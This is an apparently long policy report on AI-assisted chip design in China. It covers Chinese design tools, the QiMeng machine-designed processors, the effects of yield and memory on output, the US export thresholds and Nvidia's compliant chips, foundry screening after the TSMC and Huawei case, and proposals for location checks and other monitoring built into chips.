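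OpenROAD is a free set of programs that turns RTL into a finished layout. Andrew Kahng, the San Diego professor who tested AlphaChip, leads the project. Anyone can download it, so export controls can't block access to it. Its main weakness is access to factories. The best-known open production kits are for processes of 130 nm or older, and foundries specify commercial tools for sign-off on advanced processes.

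Morgan Stanley estimated that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens took 82% of design software revenue in China in 2024, according to a news article copied on SemiWiki, an industry forum. Reinsch and Junusova put the Chinese market at $1.69 billion in 2023 and count 87 Chinese firms among the world's 140 design software companies. If those 87 firms shared all of the remaining 18%, they would average about $3.5 million a year each, which can't pay for a competitive layout tool. Revenue varies widely among the firms, but the low average helps explain why Empyrean is buying its smaller rivals.

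### The claim of a fourfold speed-up

In September 2026 several news sites reported that AI agents had greatly sped up chip development in China. Alexandrova (2026) made the broadest claim in a headline, *AI agents have quadrupled the speed of chip development in China*. The Polish hardware site PurePC was more careful, reporting in *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026) that Empyrean claimed agents had cut one design task from four weeks to one.

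The claim seems to come from a speech that Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, gave at a chip industry exhibition. According to ITBear's *华大九天刘伟平：AI赋能EDA 开启芯片设计“人指挥智能体”新纪元* (2026), the task was laying out display panels, which Empyrean's Andes FPD tool now does automatically, cutting four weeks of work to one. A display panel repeats the same small pixel circuit millions of times, with features far larger than those on a processor, so its layout is much easier to automate than an AI chip's.

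Liu expected agents to shorten the development of complex chips by more than 80%, which would cut an 18-month project to less than four months. Empyrean's measurements support a much smaller saving. If agents made a chip layout task four times faster, and that task took up a tenth of the schedule, the same project would finish about six weeks early.

The speech also covered an agent that writes scripts for Empyrean's tools from plain-language requests. Another project links formal verification to an agent and aims for "100%" verification, though a proof covers only the rules people have specified.

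### The QiMeng processors

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have gone further in one respect by manufacturing a processor core with machine-designed logic. The academy's QiMeng family of systems is meant to automate the design of processors and their software.

The original method didn't use a language model or RTL. Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, started from examples that pair an input (an instruction and the values stored in the processor) with the correct output. Engineers can take many such examples from old test suites. For each output bit, the program then builds a diagram of decisions:

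1. It guesses that the output is always 0 or always 1.
2. It samples inputs and compares the guess with the right answers. If they all match, it keeps the guess.
3. If some don't match, it picks one input bit and splits the problem into two cases, one where that bit is 0 and one where it is 1.
4. It repeats the process for each case, and merges cases that behave alike so that the diagram stays small enough to build.

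The split in step 3 follows an old rule of Boolean algebra:

$$F(x) = \overline{x_i}\,F(x \mid x_i = 0) + x_i\,F(x \mid x_i = 1)$$

For example, a circuit with inputs a and b might need to output 1 when at least one input is 1. The guess "always 1" fails when both are 0, so the program splits the problem into two cases by the value of a. When a is 1, the output is always 1, and that case is finished. When a is 0, the output depends on b, so the program splits that case by the value of b and is done.

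The program designed a 32-bit processor core in under five hours, and the team estimates that people would need about 5,000 hours to design an equivalent one. The manufactured chip ran Linux at 300 MHz and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the core has about 4 million logic gates, while the 2023 paper puts an Intel 486 at roughly 300,000, so the core used about 13 times as many gates for similar performance.

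The five-hour figure also understates how much people did. They chose the instruction set, supplied the examples, and put the core on a chip with other parts such as a clock generator and an Ethernet controller. The five hours cover the logic but not the layout. The researchers note that engineers can improve the result with existing tools, such as Synopsys's synthesis program.

The second processor is much faster. In *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the program starts from a simple processor that runs one instruction at a time and turns it into one that runs several at once. An instruction often needs the result of the one before it, so the program adds a small circuit that predicts such results. A wrong prediction would make the processor faulty, so the circuit predicts only when the result is certain and otherwise waits. The circuit finds about 94% of the opportunities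 that a human-designed predictor finds.

The team compares this processor with Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor from the 2010s. The comparison is based on a simulated score of about 6.2 million on Dhrystone, a small benchmark from 1984. On an FPGA, the design ran Linux and other real programs correctly but averaged 2.3 clock cycles per instruction, whereas a good processor of this type should need fewer than one. In May 2025 the team was preparing to manufacture it on a 28 nm process. It has about 17 million gates, or about 68 million transistors at four per gate. AMD's MI455X accelerator has nearly 5,000 times as many.

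QiMeng's planned language model for chip design was still in the first of three stages in June 2025, and neither processor was designed with it. The team has also built smaller models that write RTL, including CodeV-R1, which has 7 billion parameters and solved 72.9% of the problems in a standard test on the first try. DeepSeek's R1, which is nearly 100 times larger, solved 64.7%. *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026) extends this work to code for whole reusable blocks. These models look more useful to Chinese chip companies than the processors do, because engineers can check RTL with ordinary tools and combine it with human work.

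### How many AI chips Chinese factories make

Chinese companies could design large AI chips before any of these systems existed. Huawei launched its Ascend 910, made by TSMC, in 2019. Huawei then lost TSMC as a supplier and moved its AI chips to SMIC, which has never had an EUV scanner. Huawei kept its design team, but SMIC's manufacturing was several years behind TSMC's.

Revenue growth gives little sign that chip design in China is lagging behind manufacturing. Between 2018 and 2024, design revenue grew by 156% and manufacturing revenue by 144% (Caixin Global, 2025). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025) describes notable progress in Chinese chip design and leaves open whether SMIC will have enough advanced capacity to make both Huawei's phone processors and its AI chips.

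Public estimates of AI chip output are scarce and go out of date quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That number may be low, because Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that SMIC had raised its yield, the share of Ascend chips that work, from 20% to 40% in about a year. Kessler's number and the 40% yield are probably both too low for late 2026, because SMIC was improving quickly.

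China's plans for chip production are more ambitious than its measured output. Wccftech's *China Is Expected to Significantly Increase AI Chip Production* (2025) repeats a Financial Times report that China intended to raise its AI chip output up to threefold. Local governments have set targets for chip self-sufficiency, with Beijing aiming for 100% by 2027, according to The Standard's *China targets higher chip self sufficiency to reduce US reliance says Nikkei*. Ryu Yongwook, a political scientist in Singapore, told DW that the current level is "nowhere near it". DW also reports that SMIC had record revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025, but that total covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, so it is a poor measure of AI chip output.

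Memory may be a tighter limit than logic. Rhodium Group says Huawei's Ascend chips depended entirely on HBM from South Korea. The United States restricted those sales in December 2024, but the plan had leaked six months earlier, giving Huawei time to stockpile. Rhodium Group thought the stockpile might cover Huawei's production targets for 2025. After that, China would need its own HBM, most likely from the memory maker CXMT.

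### Wafers, yield and performance in one calculation

A country's output of computing power from its own factories depends on four numbers:

$$C = W \times N \times Y \times P$$

W is the number of wafers factories use for AI chips, N is the number of chips per wafer, Y is the yield, and P is the performance of each working chip. The table below uses invented round numbers, not estimates of Chinese production. It starts with 10,000 wafers a month, 60 large chips per wafer, a yield of 30% and one unit of performance per chip.

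| Case | Yield | Performance per chip | Total computing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 1.0 | 180,000 | |
| Design 10% better | 30% | 1.1 | 198,000 | +10% |
| Process one node newer | 30% | 1.5 | 270,000 | +50% |
| Yield doubled | 60% | 1.0 | 360,000 | +100% |

The factor of 1.5 for a newer node is a reasonable guess. Going by Ahmad and Wagner's densities, TSMC's 5 nm process fits about 22% more transistors into the same area than SMIC's N+3, and each transistor also uses less energy. A two-node gap would give a factor of 2.25.

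It would take about seven successive design gains of 10% to match the doubling of yield. Design gains also give no lasting advantage, because AMD and Nvidia can use similar AI to improve their own circuits. SMIC could close much of the gap in yield, because TSMC's yields are already high and have less room to rise. Raising SMIC's yield from 30% to 60% and making 50% more wafers would triple its output without any change to the designs.

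By the same numbers, design software is a weak lever on total computing. If a cut-off forced Chinese companies onto domestic tools that made every chip 10% slower, they would lose 18,000 units a month. If SMIC lost servicing for its scanners and its yield fell from 30% to 25%, they would lose 30,000. A cut-off would do much more damage if it stopped some designs altogether, but Huawei's record since 2019 suggests that the largest company would still be able to design chips.

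### When a better design is worth more

The table treats a design gain as extra speed. A design gain that makes the chip smaller is worth more, because more chips fit on each wafer and each one is less likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random and any defect ruins a chip, then:

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

Here A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 30% means that AD is about 1.2. If designers make the chip 10% smaller, yield rises to about 34% and the wafer holds 11% more chips, so the factory gets 25% more working chips. At a yield of 80%, the same saving gives only 14% more. AI that saves area should therefore help SMIC's customers more than TSMC's. In practice companies switch off faulty sections of a large chip and sell the rest, which shrinks the difference. AI's savings so far have also been smaller than 10%. A 4% cut in the area of the whole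 die, which is perhaps what OpenAI's new arithmetic circuits saved on Jalapeño, would give about 9% more working chips at a 30% yield.

A shortage of memory changes the comparison completely. If M is the supply of HBM stacks and each chip needs m of them, then:

$$C = \min\left(W \times N \times Y,\ \frac{M}{m}\right) \times P$$

Suppose the example country has 960,000 HBM stacks a month and each chip needs eight. It can finish only 120,000 chips, which leaves 60,000 good dies without memory. Doubling the yield would only add to those unused dies, whereas a chip that does 10% more work with the same memory would raise total compute by 10%. If HBM is China's tightest limit, design matters more than the table suggests. But the designs would have to make better use of memory, as Jalapeño's does, because faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is already waiting for data.

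Specialised chips could bring larger gains than either of these. Li (2026), writing for the company Nova Silicon, argues in *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* that autonomous agents could build a different chip for each kind of AI model, training method or agent workload, but offers no measurements. Jalapeño is the best evidence that specialisation helps, since it beat Nvidia's Blackwell systems on work per kilowatt. However, it also had newer memory and a newer TSMC process, so part of its lead came from factories that Chinese companies can't use. A specialised chip that doubled performance on one task would match the doubling of yield in the table, but only for that task, and each new version would need its own masks.

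Better software can raise the useful performance of existing chips. Most AI programs target Nvidia's chips, and rewriting them for a Chinese accelerator takes skilled work. QiMeng includes a translator that combines a language model with automatic checking. Zhang and colleagues report that 91.7% of the programs it converted from Nvidia's language to that of Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company, computed the right answer. The figure for OpenAI's o1, now an old model, was 48.2%. Such a translator could put idle domestic chips to work without requiring new wafers.

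Chinese companies can also link many weaker chips together. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one system, while Nvidia's GB200 rack joins 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system had about 300 petaflops of computing power against 180 for Nvidia's, and used about four times as much electricity. Huawei therefore got 1.7 times the computing power from more than five times as many chips. Good network design let the system run models that are too large for a few weak chips. But linking chips doesn't add to the total computing power that the factories produce, and some of that power is lost while chips wait for each other. It also means that clusters of a given computing power are larger and use more electricity, which should make them easier for outsiders to detect.

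## Chips designed to fit under an export limit

Chinese factories make too few advanced chips to meet demand, so Chinese companies also want American ones. US export rules determine which of those need a licence by scoring each chip on its speed and size. Because the limits are published, engineers know exactly what to stay below, and Nvidia has repeatedly built chips for the Chinese market that fell below the limits. If AI makes redesign faster, compliant chips could arrive before officials can revise the rules, and they could also be better.

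### How the rules score a chip

AI chips spend most of their effort on multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The present limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which defines total processing performance (TPP) as:

$$\mathrm{TPP} = 2 \times \mathrm{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

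A chip's score under the rule is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is the rule's main threshold. If a chip handles several number formats, its highest score counts.

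Performance density divides that score by A, the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\mathrm{TPP}}{A}$$

The area used to calculate density excludes dies made with older, flat transistors. Without a density limit, a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones that each scored below 4,800.

Nvidia's H200 is far above the export limits, and its H20, made for China, is just below them. Both use an 814-square-millimetre processor die. The H200's speed and TPP come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl. One teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second.

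| Chip | Speed at 16 bits | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989.5 teraFLOPS | 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832 | 15,832 / 814 = 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 teraFLOPS | 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368 | 2,368 / 814 = 2.9 |

A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if it matches any row below. For other chips, such as those for gaming, only the first row applies.

| TPP | Performance density |
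|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The H20 falls below the export thresholds, with a total processing performance (TPP) 1% below 2,400 and a performance density 9% below 3.2. A faster chip would have needed much more silicon to stay within the limits. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimetres of logic to keep its density below 3.2. At 2,400, the density limit drops to 1.6, which doubles the minimum area to 1,500 square millimetres. A chip just under 4,800 would need 3,000 square millimetres, or nearly four dies of the H20's size.

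### Four years of moves and countermoves

The US government told Nvidia in August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued that October, required a licence only for chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scored 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400, kept the arithmetic speed the same and sold the chip as the A800. It made the H800 the same way from the H100, whose links ran at 900.

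Slower links between chips make it harder to train one model on thousands of them, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, and the A800 and H800 then needed a licence based on their processing scores alone.

Nvidia answered with the H20, which kept fast links and memory but lost most of its arithmetic speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would also need a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, but the government relented in July.

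| Date | Move | Time since the move it followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US government restricts the A100 and H100 | |
| November 2022 | Nvidia offers the A800 | 2 months |
| March 2023 | Nvidia offers the H800 | 7 months after the restriction |
| October 2023 | BIS announces the current limits, in force from 17 November | 11 months after the A800 |
| February 2024 | Nvidia is shipping licence-free replacements to China | 4 months |
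| April 2025 | US government restricts the H20 | 14 months |
| July 2025 | US government says it will license the H20 | 3 months |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces H200 sales to China | 5 months |
| January 2026 | BIS turns the announcement into a rule | 5 weeks |

Slow rulemaking helped Nvidia sell chips in China more than fast engineering did. Nvidia had a compliant chip on sale there for about 26 of the 32 months between August 2022 and April 2025. Redesigning its chips instantly would have added at most six months. If officials had responded to each chip in half the time, they would have cut about 13 of the 26 months.

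### The H200 and the thresholds in force

The H200 still needs a licence, but Chinese buyers now have a real chance of getting one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the December announcement allowed sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

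The MI325X scores 20,800, 1% below the new ceiling. This time officials seem to have fitted the limit to existing chips.

The conditions also leave little room for chips made specially for China. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP, so a variant with no American customers would have a quota of zero. Exporters must also show that Chinese orders won't delay American ones, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples from every shipment.

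The quota would still allow just under a million H200s, according to an estimate cited in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a 2026 memo by Tang and Tran for the Institute for Security and Technology. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Tang and Tran put the H20 at about a sixth of the H200's power. Sales also depend on Beijing, which has reportedly approved some imports on the condition that the buyer also purchase Chinese chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the U.S. official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

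Export thresholds do not stop smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be 1.2 million chips if all were H100s, which draw 1.25 kilowatts each in a large cluster before cooling. The number would be lower if many were newer models, which use more power. If the estimate is close, smuggling has supplied about as much computing power as the H200 quota would allow.

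### What faster design would change

Nvidia produced the A800, H800 and H20 within months because it limited dies it had already designed. AI can't speed up that process much, but it could make it practical to design a new chip for an export limit, with every part of the design devoted to capabilities that don't count toward the limit's score.

Memory bandwidth is the clearest example, because TPP and performance density both leave it out. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that more bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use chips more efficiently. It matters at least as much when a finished model answers users. As a rough guide, the time for one step of a calculation is:

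$$t = \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{B}{M}\right)$$

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the chip's speed, B is the amount of data it must read and M is its memory bandwidth. Suppose a model has 80 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, and writing one token means reading all of them and doing 160 billion operations. The H20's memory moves 4,000 gigabytes a second, so reading the parameters takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about half a millisecond. The H200's memory moves 4,800 gigabytes a second, so reading takes 16.7 milliseconds. For a single user, the H20 therefore runs at 83% of the H200's speed with 15% of its TPP.

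The H20's advantage shrinks when many people use the chip at once, because it can read the parameters from memory once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each additional user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 200 on the H200. TPP is therefore a useful measure, especially for training, but a poor guide to how well a chip runs a trained model to answer questions.

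A designer could use other gaps in the score:

- **Idle time.** TPP counts theoretical peak speed. A chip that keeps its arithmetic units busy 80% of the time does twice the work of one that manages 40%, for the same score.
- **Short numbers.** The score is proportional to bit length, so a chip limited to 2,368 can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but 592 trillion on 4-bit ones. A model that works well in 4 bits gets four times as many operations.
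- **Zeros.** The rule rates chips on matrices without zeros to skip, so circuits that skip zeros add useful speed and no points.

AI design tools suit the task of designing chips under an export limit, because the limits are exact and a program can score every candidate against both the rule and a chosen workload. They could produce a compliant chip that runs one family of models much better than expected from its total processing performance (TPP).

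Designing a chip to fit under an export limit still takes time and money. Even if OpenAI had designed Jalapeño in two weeks, the chip would have needed about 13.5 months to reach its planned first use. Nvidia's compliant chips were on sale for 8 to 14 months before the government restricted them. If a company had started designing a new chip when a rule came out, the chip could have reached customers just as officials moved to restrict it.

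The total processing performance (TPP) and performance density thresholds have stood since November 2023, which would have been enough time to design a chip around them. But the US government can still restrict a single product by letter, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold H20 stock and commitments to suppliers. AI makes it cheaper to design a new chip, but it doesn't reduce the loss on chips a company has already ordered from the factory.

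A company couldn't avoid the rules by moving its design work abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept US controls in force worldwide for foreign-made advanced chips that depend on American technology.

### What each reply would cost

The most direct response to chips designed to fit under an export limit is to include memory in the limit. The United States already restricts high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, under controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) introduced with compliance from 31 December 2024. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) gives the limit as 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory's package. This limit doesn't cover memory already packaged with an AI processor, and the 6,500 ceiling of January 2026 affects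 only how officials review a licence application.

A bandwidth threshold for finished chips would close the gap that Nvidia used to export the H20. It would also restrict more graphics and scientific computing products, which need fast memory too, and designers would look for ways around the definition. To block one workaround, the January 2026 rule requires exporters to count all traffic between a chip and its memory as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. Lowering the density limits would cost Nvidia and AMD sales of weaker data-centre chips, and Chinese designers would probably gain some of those customers.

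Officials can also count a buyer's total computing power, so that buyers gain nothing by dividing it among weaker chips. The November 2026 rule does this for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million TPP across all linked sites, or about 758 H200s. However, the total includes only chips that meet the licence thresholds, so a data centre containing only chips designed to stay under them would not reach 12 million TPP.

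Users can also split a job across several clusters to stay below a monitoring threshold. Tang and Tran describe a working group whose members thought the threshold might have to be ten times lower if a sensitive job could run across about ten separate clusters. Cloud companies would then have to collect more data on ordinary customers, including academic researchers and startups.

Broader definitions make compliance harder for honest companies too. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on its 2022 rule, one respondent said that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and another counted tens of millions of affected items. BIS disagreed that the rule was so obscure, but simplified the chip entry. BIS had to clear up confusion again in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered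 Entities* (2026). Companies had been unsure whether the licence requirement still applied to Chinese firms' operations abroad, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration that had absorbed the requirement. BIS did not formally repeal that scheme until November 2026.

BIS can make rules faster without new powers. It issued the January 2026 rule without a public comment period, and a letter to one company can take effect within a day. The agency accepts that consulting industry reduces unintended consequences, but says that a six-month wait before its 2022 rule took effect would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

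Rules written quickly can contain mistakes, though. In January 2025 BIS published a licence table that applied its main control to every chip in the entry except the most powerful ones. It fixed the table 26 days later, and another part of the regulations had stated the requirement correctly, so the error probably did little damage. Quick rulemaking also lets a government loosen a limit within weeks, as happened with the H20, which gives companies less reason to plan around any particular limit and allies less reason to copy it.

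Rules can also require a foundry to treat an advanced chip as controlled unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches for it. This makes it harder to get a chip through with a misleading datasheet, but doesn't stop one whose accurate score is 1% below the limit. Most of the burden would fall on designers with no connection to China, who also have to seek approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected about 1,700 extra submissions from its version of the rule, and it postponed the approval deadline for designers from April to the end of December (BIS, 2026).

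## Checking designs at the foundry and monitoring inside the chip

Every advanced chip passes through a foundry, whoever designed it. If AI lets many more firms design AI chips, governments will depend more on the few foundries to notice which designs need a licence. TSMC, the largest of them, missed an important one, learning in 2024 that it had been making dies for Huawei, a customer it had dropped four years earlier.

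### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US sanctions. In October 2024, news outlets reported that TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, then the most advanced AI chip from any Chinese company, and found a TSMC die inside. According to The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department.

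TSMC matched the die to a design from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipping to it, PhoneArena reports. Huawei allegedly gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as an ordinary customer, according to TechSpot, citing Reuters. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC had received a suspicious order resembling the Huawei processor. So a foundry may be able to recognise a design it already knows to look for.

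By then Huawei had a large stock of dies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites an estimate of more than two million, though it disputes other conclusions in the report that the estimate comes from. Huawei's later 910C uses two dies per chip, so two million dies would be enough for about a million chips, five times the 200,000 AI chips that US official Jeffrey Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025.

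The US government responded within weeks. It ordered TSMC to stop sending China advanced chips, which *The Chip Blockade Tightens* (Harrison, 2024) describes as those of 7 nm or finer. In January 2025 it added 14 entities in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List. TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, so a $1 billion fine would imply sales of at least $500 million.

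In this case, TSMC's records were good enough to trace the die to a customer once someone had it. Its screening worked badly, since the tracing began only after an outside firm had taken apart a finished product.

### What the foundry rule presumes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS explains why that wasn't enough. A chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance thresholds. A customer can order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway.

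BIS therefore chose tests that don't depend on the customer's honesty. The foundry must presume that any logic die made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip, which needs a licence for export to any country. It can set the presumption aside in three cases:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions for temporary "authorised" status.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
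- A packaging company on an approved list attests to the same limit.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors from the size of the dies:

$$N = d_1 A_1 + d_2 A_2 + \dots + d_n A_n$$

Here A is the area of each advanced logic die in the package and d is the number of transistors its process can fit per unit of area. At 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, a single die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 217 square millimetres. Most phone processors are smaller than that, while the largest AI dies are nearly four times that size.

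The rule's first approved list named 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent company, and 24 packaging companies. It included Broadcom, which turned OpenAI's Jalapeño design into a layout, but not OpenAI itself.

Authorised status is for less established firms. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country that the United States trusts on export controls, and must have no parent company in China or another restricted country. It must also let the foundry report on it every quarter. The report lists the products and quantities sold and includes a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination.

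Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have qualified as an approved or authorised designer. The rule would probably have stopped its orders unless the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A front company in a trusted country would be harder to catch, because it could pass the nationality test and only a check of its business would expose it.

The rule is still in force. BIS has since given foundries fewer ways to accept designs from unapproved companies, but it has extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April 2026 to the end of December. Under the original timetable, a designer that applies keeps its authorised status for only 180 days while it waits for an answer.

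### Would cheap design overload the checks?

The transistor test should work for any number of designs. A foundry knows the node and die area of every order, so the work of checking each design doesn't increase with the number of designs. The price of masks also keeps the number of orders far below the number of designs that AI could produce.

Checking customers takes more work, and some of it falls on the government. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials can decide 30 applications a month and AI-assisted startups send in 50. After nine months the backlog would be 180 applications, or six months of work, and from then on new applicants would lose their authorised status before they got an answer. A fairly small shortage of staff could therefore shut out honest newcomers. BIS also considers an applicant's export record and history of buying advanced chips, and a two-person company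 has neither.

"Designless" companies, which would leave chip design to an AI firm, pose another problem. BIS accepts only applicants that have designed or packaged chips or have credible plans to, because others can't vouch for a chip's performance. The AI firm would therefore need the approval. Officials would have fewer firms to vet, but the approved firm would be ordering dies for another company, as Sophgo allegedly did. Approval would mean little unless the firm also had to identify its customers.

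### Splitting a design and recognising one

A designer might try to stay under the 30-billion-transistor limit by dividing a large chip among several dies, but the rule adds up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in the package. AMD's MI455X accelerator, for example, has 320 billion transistors across 12 logic dies. That averages about 27 billion per die, so a typical die would pass on its own, but the total is more than ten times the limit.

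Ordering the dies from separate foundries doesn't avoid this, because they still have to be joined in one package. If the packaging company isn't on the approved list, the presumption still applies. The rule is weaker against a buyer who leaves the dies in separate small packages and connects them on a circuit board. Each package could pass, but moving data between packages is slower and takes more energy than moving it within one, so the buyer would get a worse computer. AI could make such a design cheaper to produce without removing that penalty.

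AI might also help foundries recognise an AI chip from its layout. A large accelerator usually contains thousands of identical arithmetic units in a regular pattern, along with circuits that connect to HBM. The software that corrects masks already processes every shape in the layout, so a model could probably learn to spot these patterns in the same files. Foundries would need permission for the scan in their contracts, or a rule that overrides the contracts.

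The closest measured result is for classifiers that monitor running computers rather than chip layouts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but that nobody had systematically tested them against users trying to disguise their work. Suppose a layout classifier were 95% accurate on both AI chips and other designs, and 20 of the 1,000 new designs a foundry received in a year were undeclared AI chips. It would flag 19 of those chips and about 49 harmless designs. Only 28% of the flags would be correct, but a foundry could manually review all 68 flagged designs in a year.

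A determined customer could use the same AI tools to make a layout look less typical, which would fairly easily defeat a search for copies of known Huawei designs. Disguising the arithmetic units and memory connections would be harder, since the chip can't work without them and moving them around makes it larger and slower. The transistor test doesn't depend on appearance, so recognition works better as an addition to it than as a replacement.

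### Which monitoring features already exist

Foundry checks end when a chip leaves the factory, but governments also want to know where the chip goes and what it does. Several proposals would build this monitoring into the chip. Ansari sorts 20 monitoring measures by how close they are to use, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Those usable now are mostly administrative, such as billing records at cloud companies, physical inspection and analysis of trade data. The table covers the proposals that involve the chip itself, with Ansari's ratings.

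| Feature | Rating | New silicon needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term | No |
| Registry of chips by identifier | Near-term | No |
| Tamper-resistant meter of calculations | Requires research and development | Yes |
| Off-switch controlled by a renewable licence | Requires research and development | Yes |
| Approval of a training run by several governments | Speculative | Probably |

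A location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. If the round trip takes t seconds and light travels at speed c, the chip can be no farther away than:

$$d_{\max} = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A reply within one millisecond places the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. A dishonest owner can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. A chip that never replies fast enough needs an inspection. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

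The location check depends on the secret key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location by having another computer near the server answer in its place. They regard protecting the key as the main security problem. Physical inspection with security cameras avoids this problem and could start immediately, but the country being inspected has to let the inspectors in.

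Nvidia already has a free software tool, Fleet Intelligence, for checking where its chips are. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines server data with signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites an estimate from the Georgetown research centre CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from its neighbour.

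A smuggler won't install the monitoring tool, but it can still help if Nvidia compares the number of chips reporting with the number it sold. A customer that bought 10,000 chips but has only 8,000 reporting will have to explain the difference.

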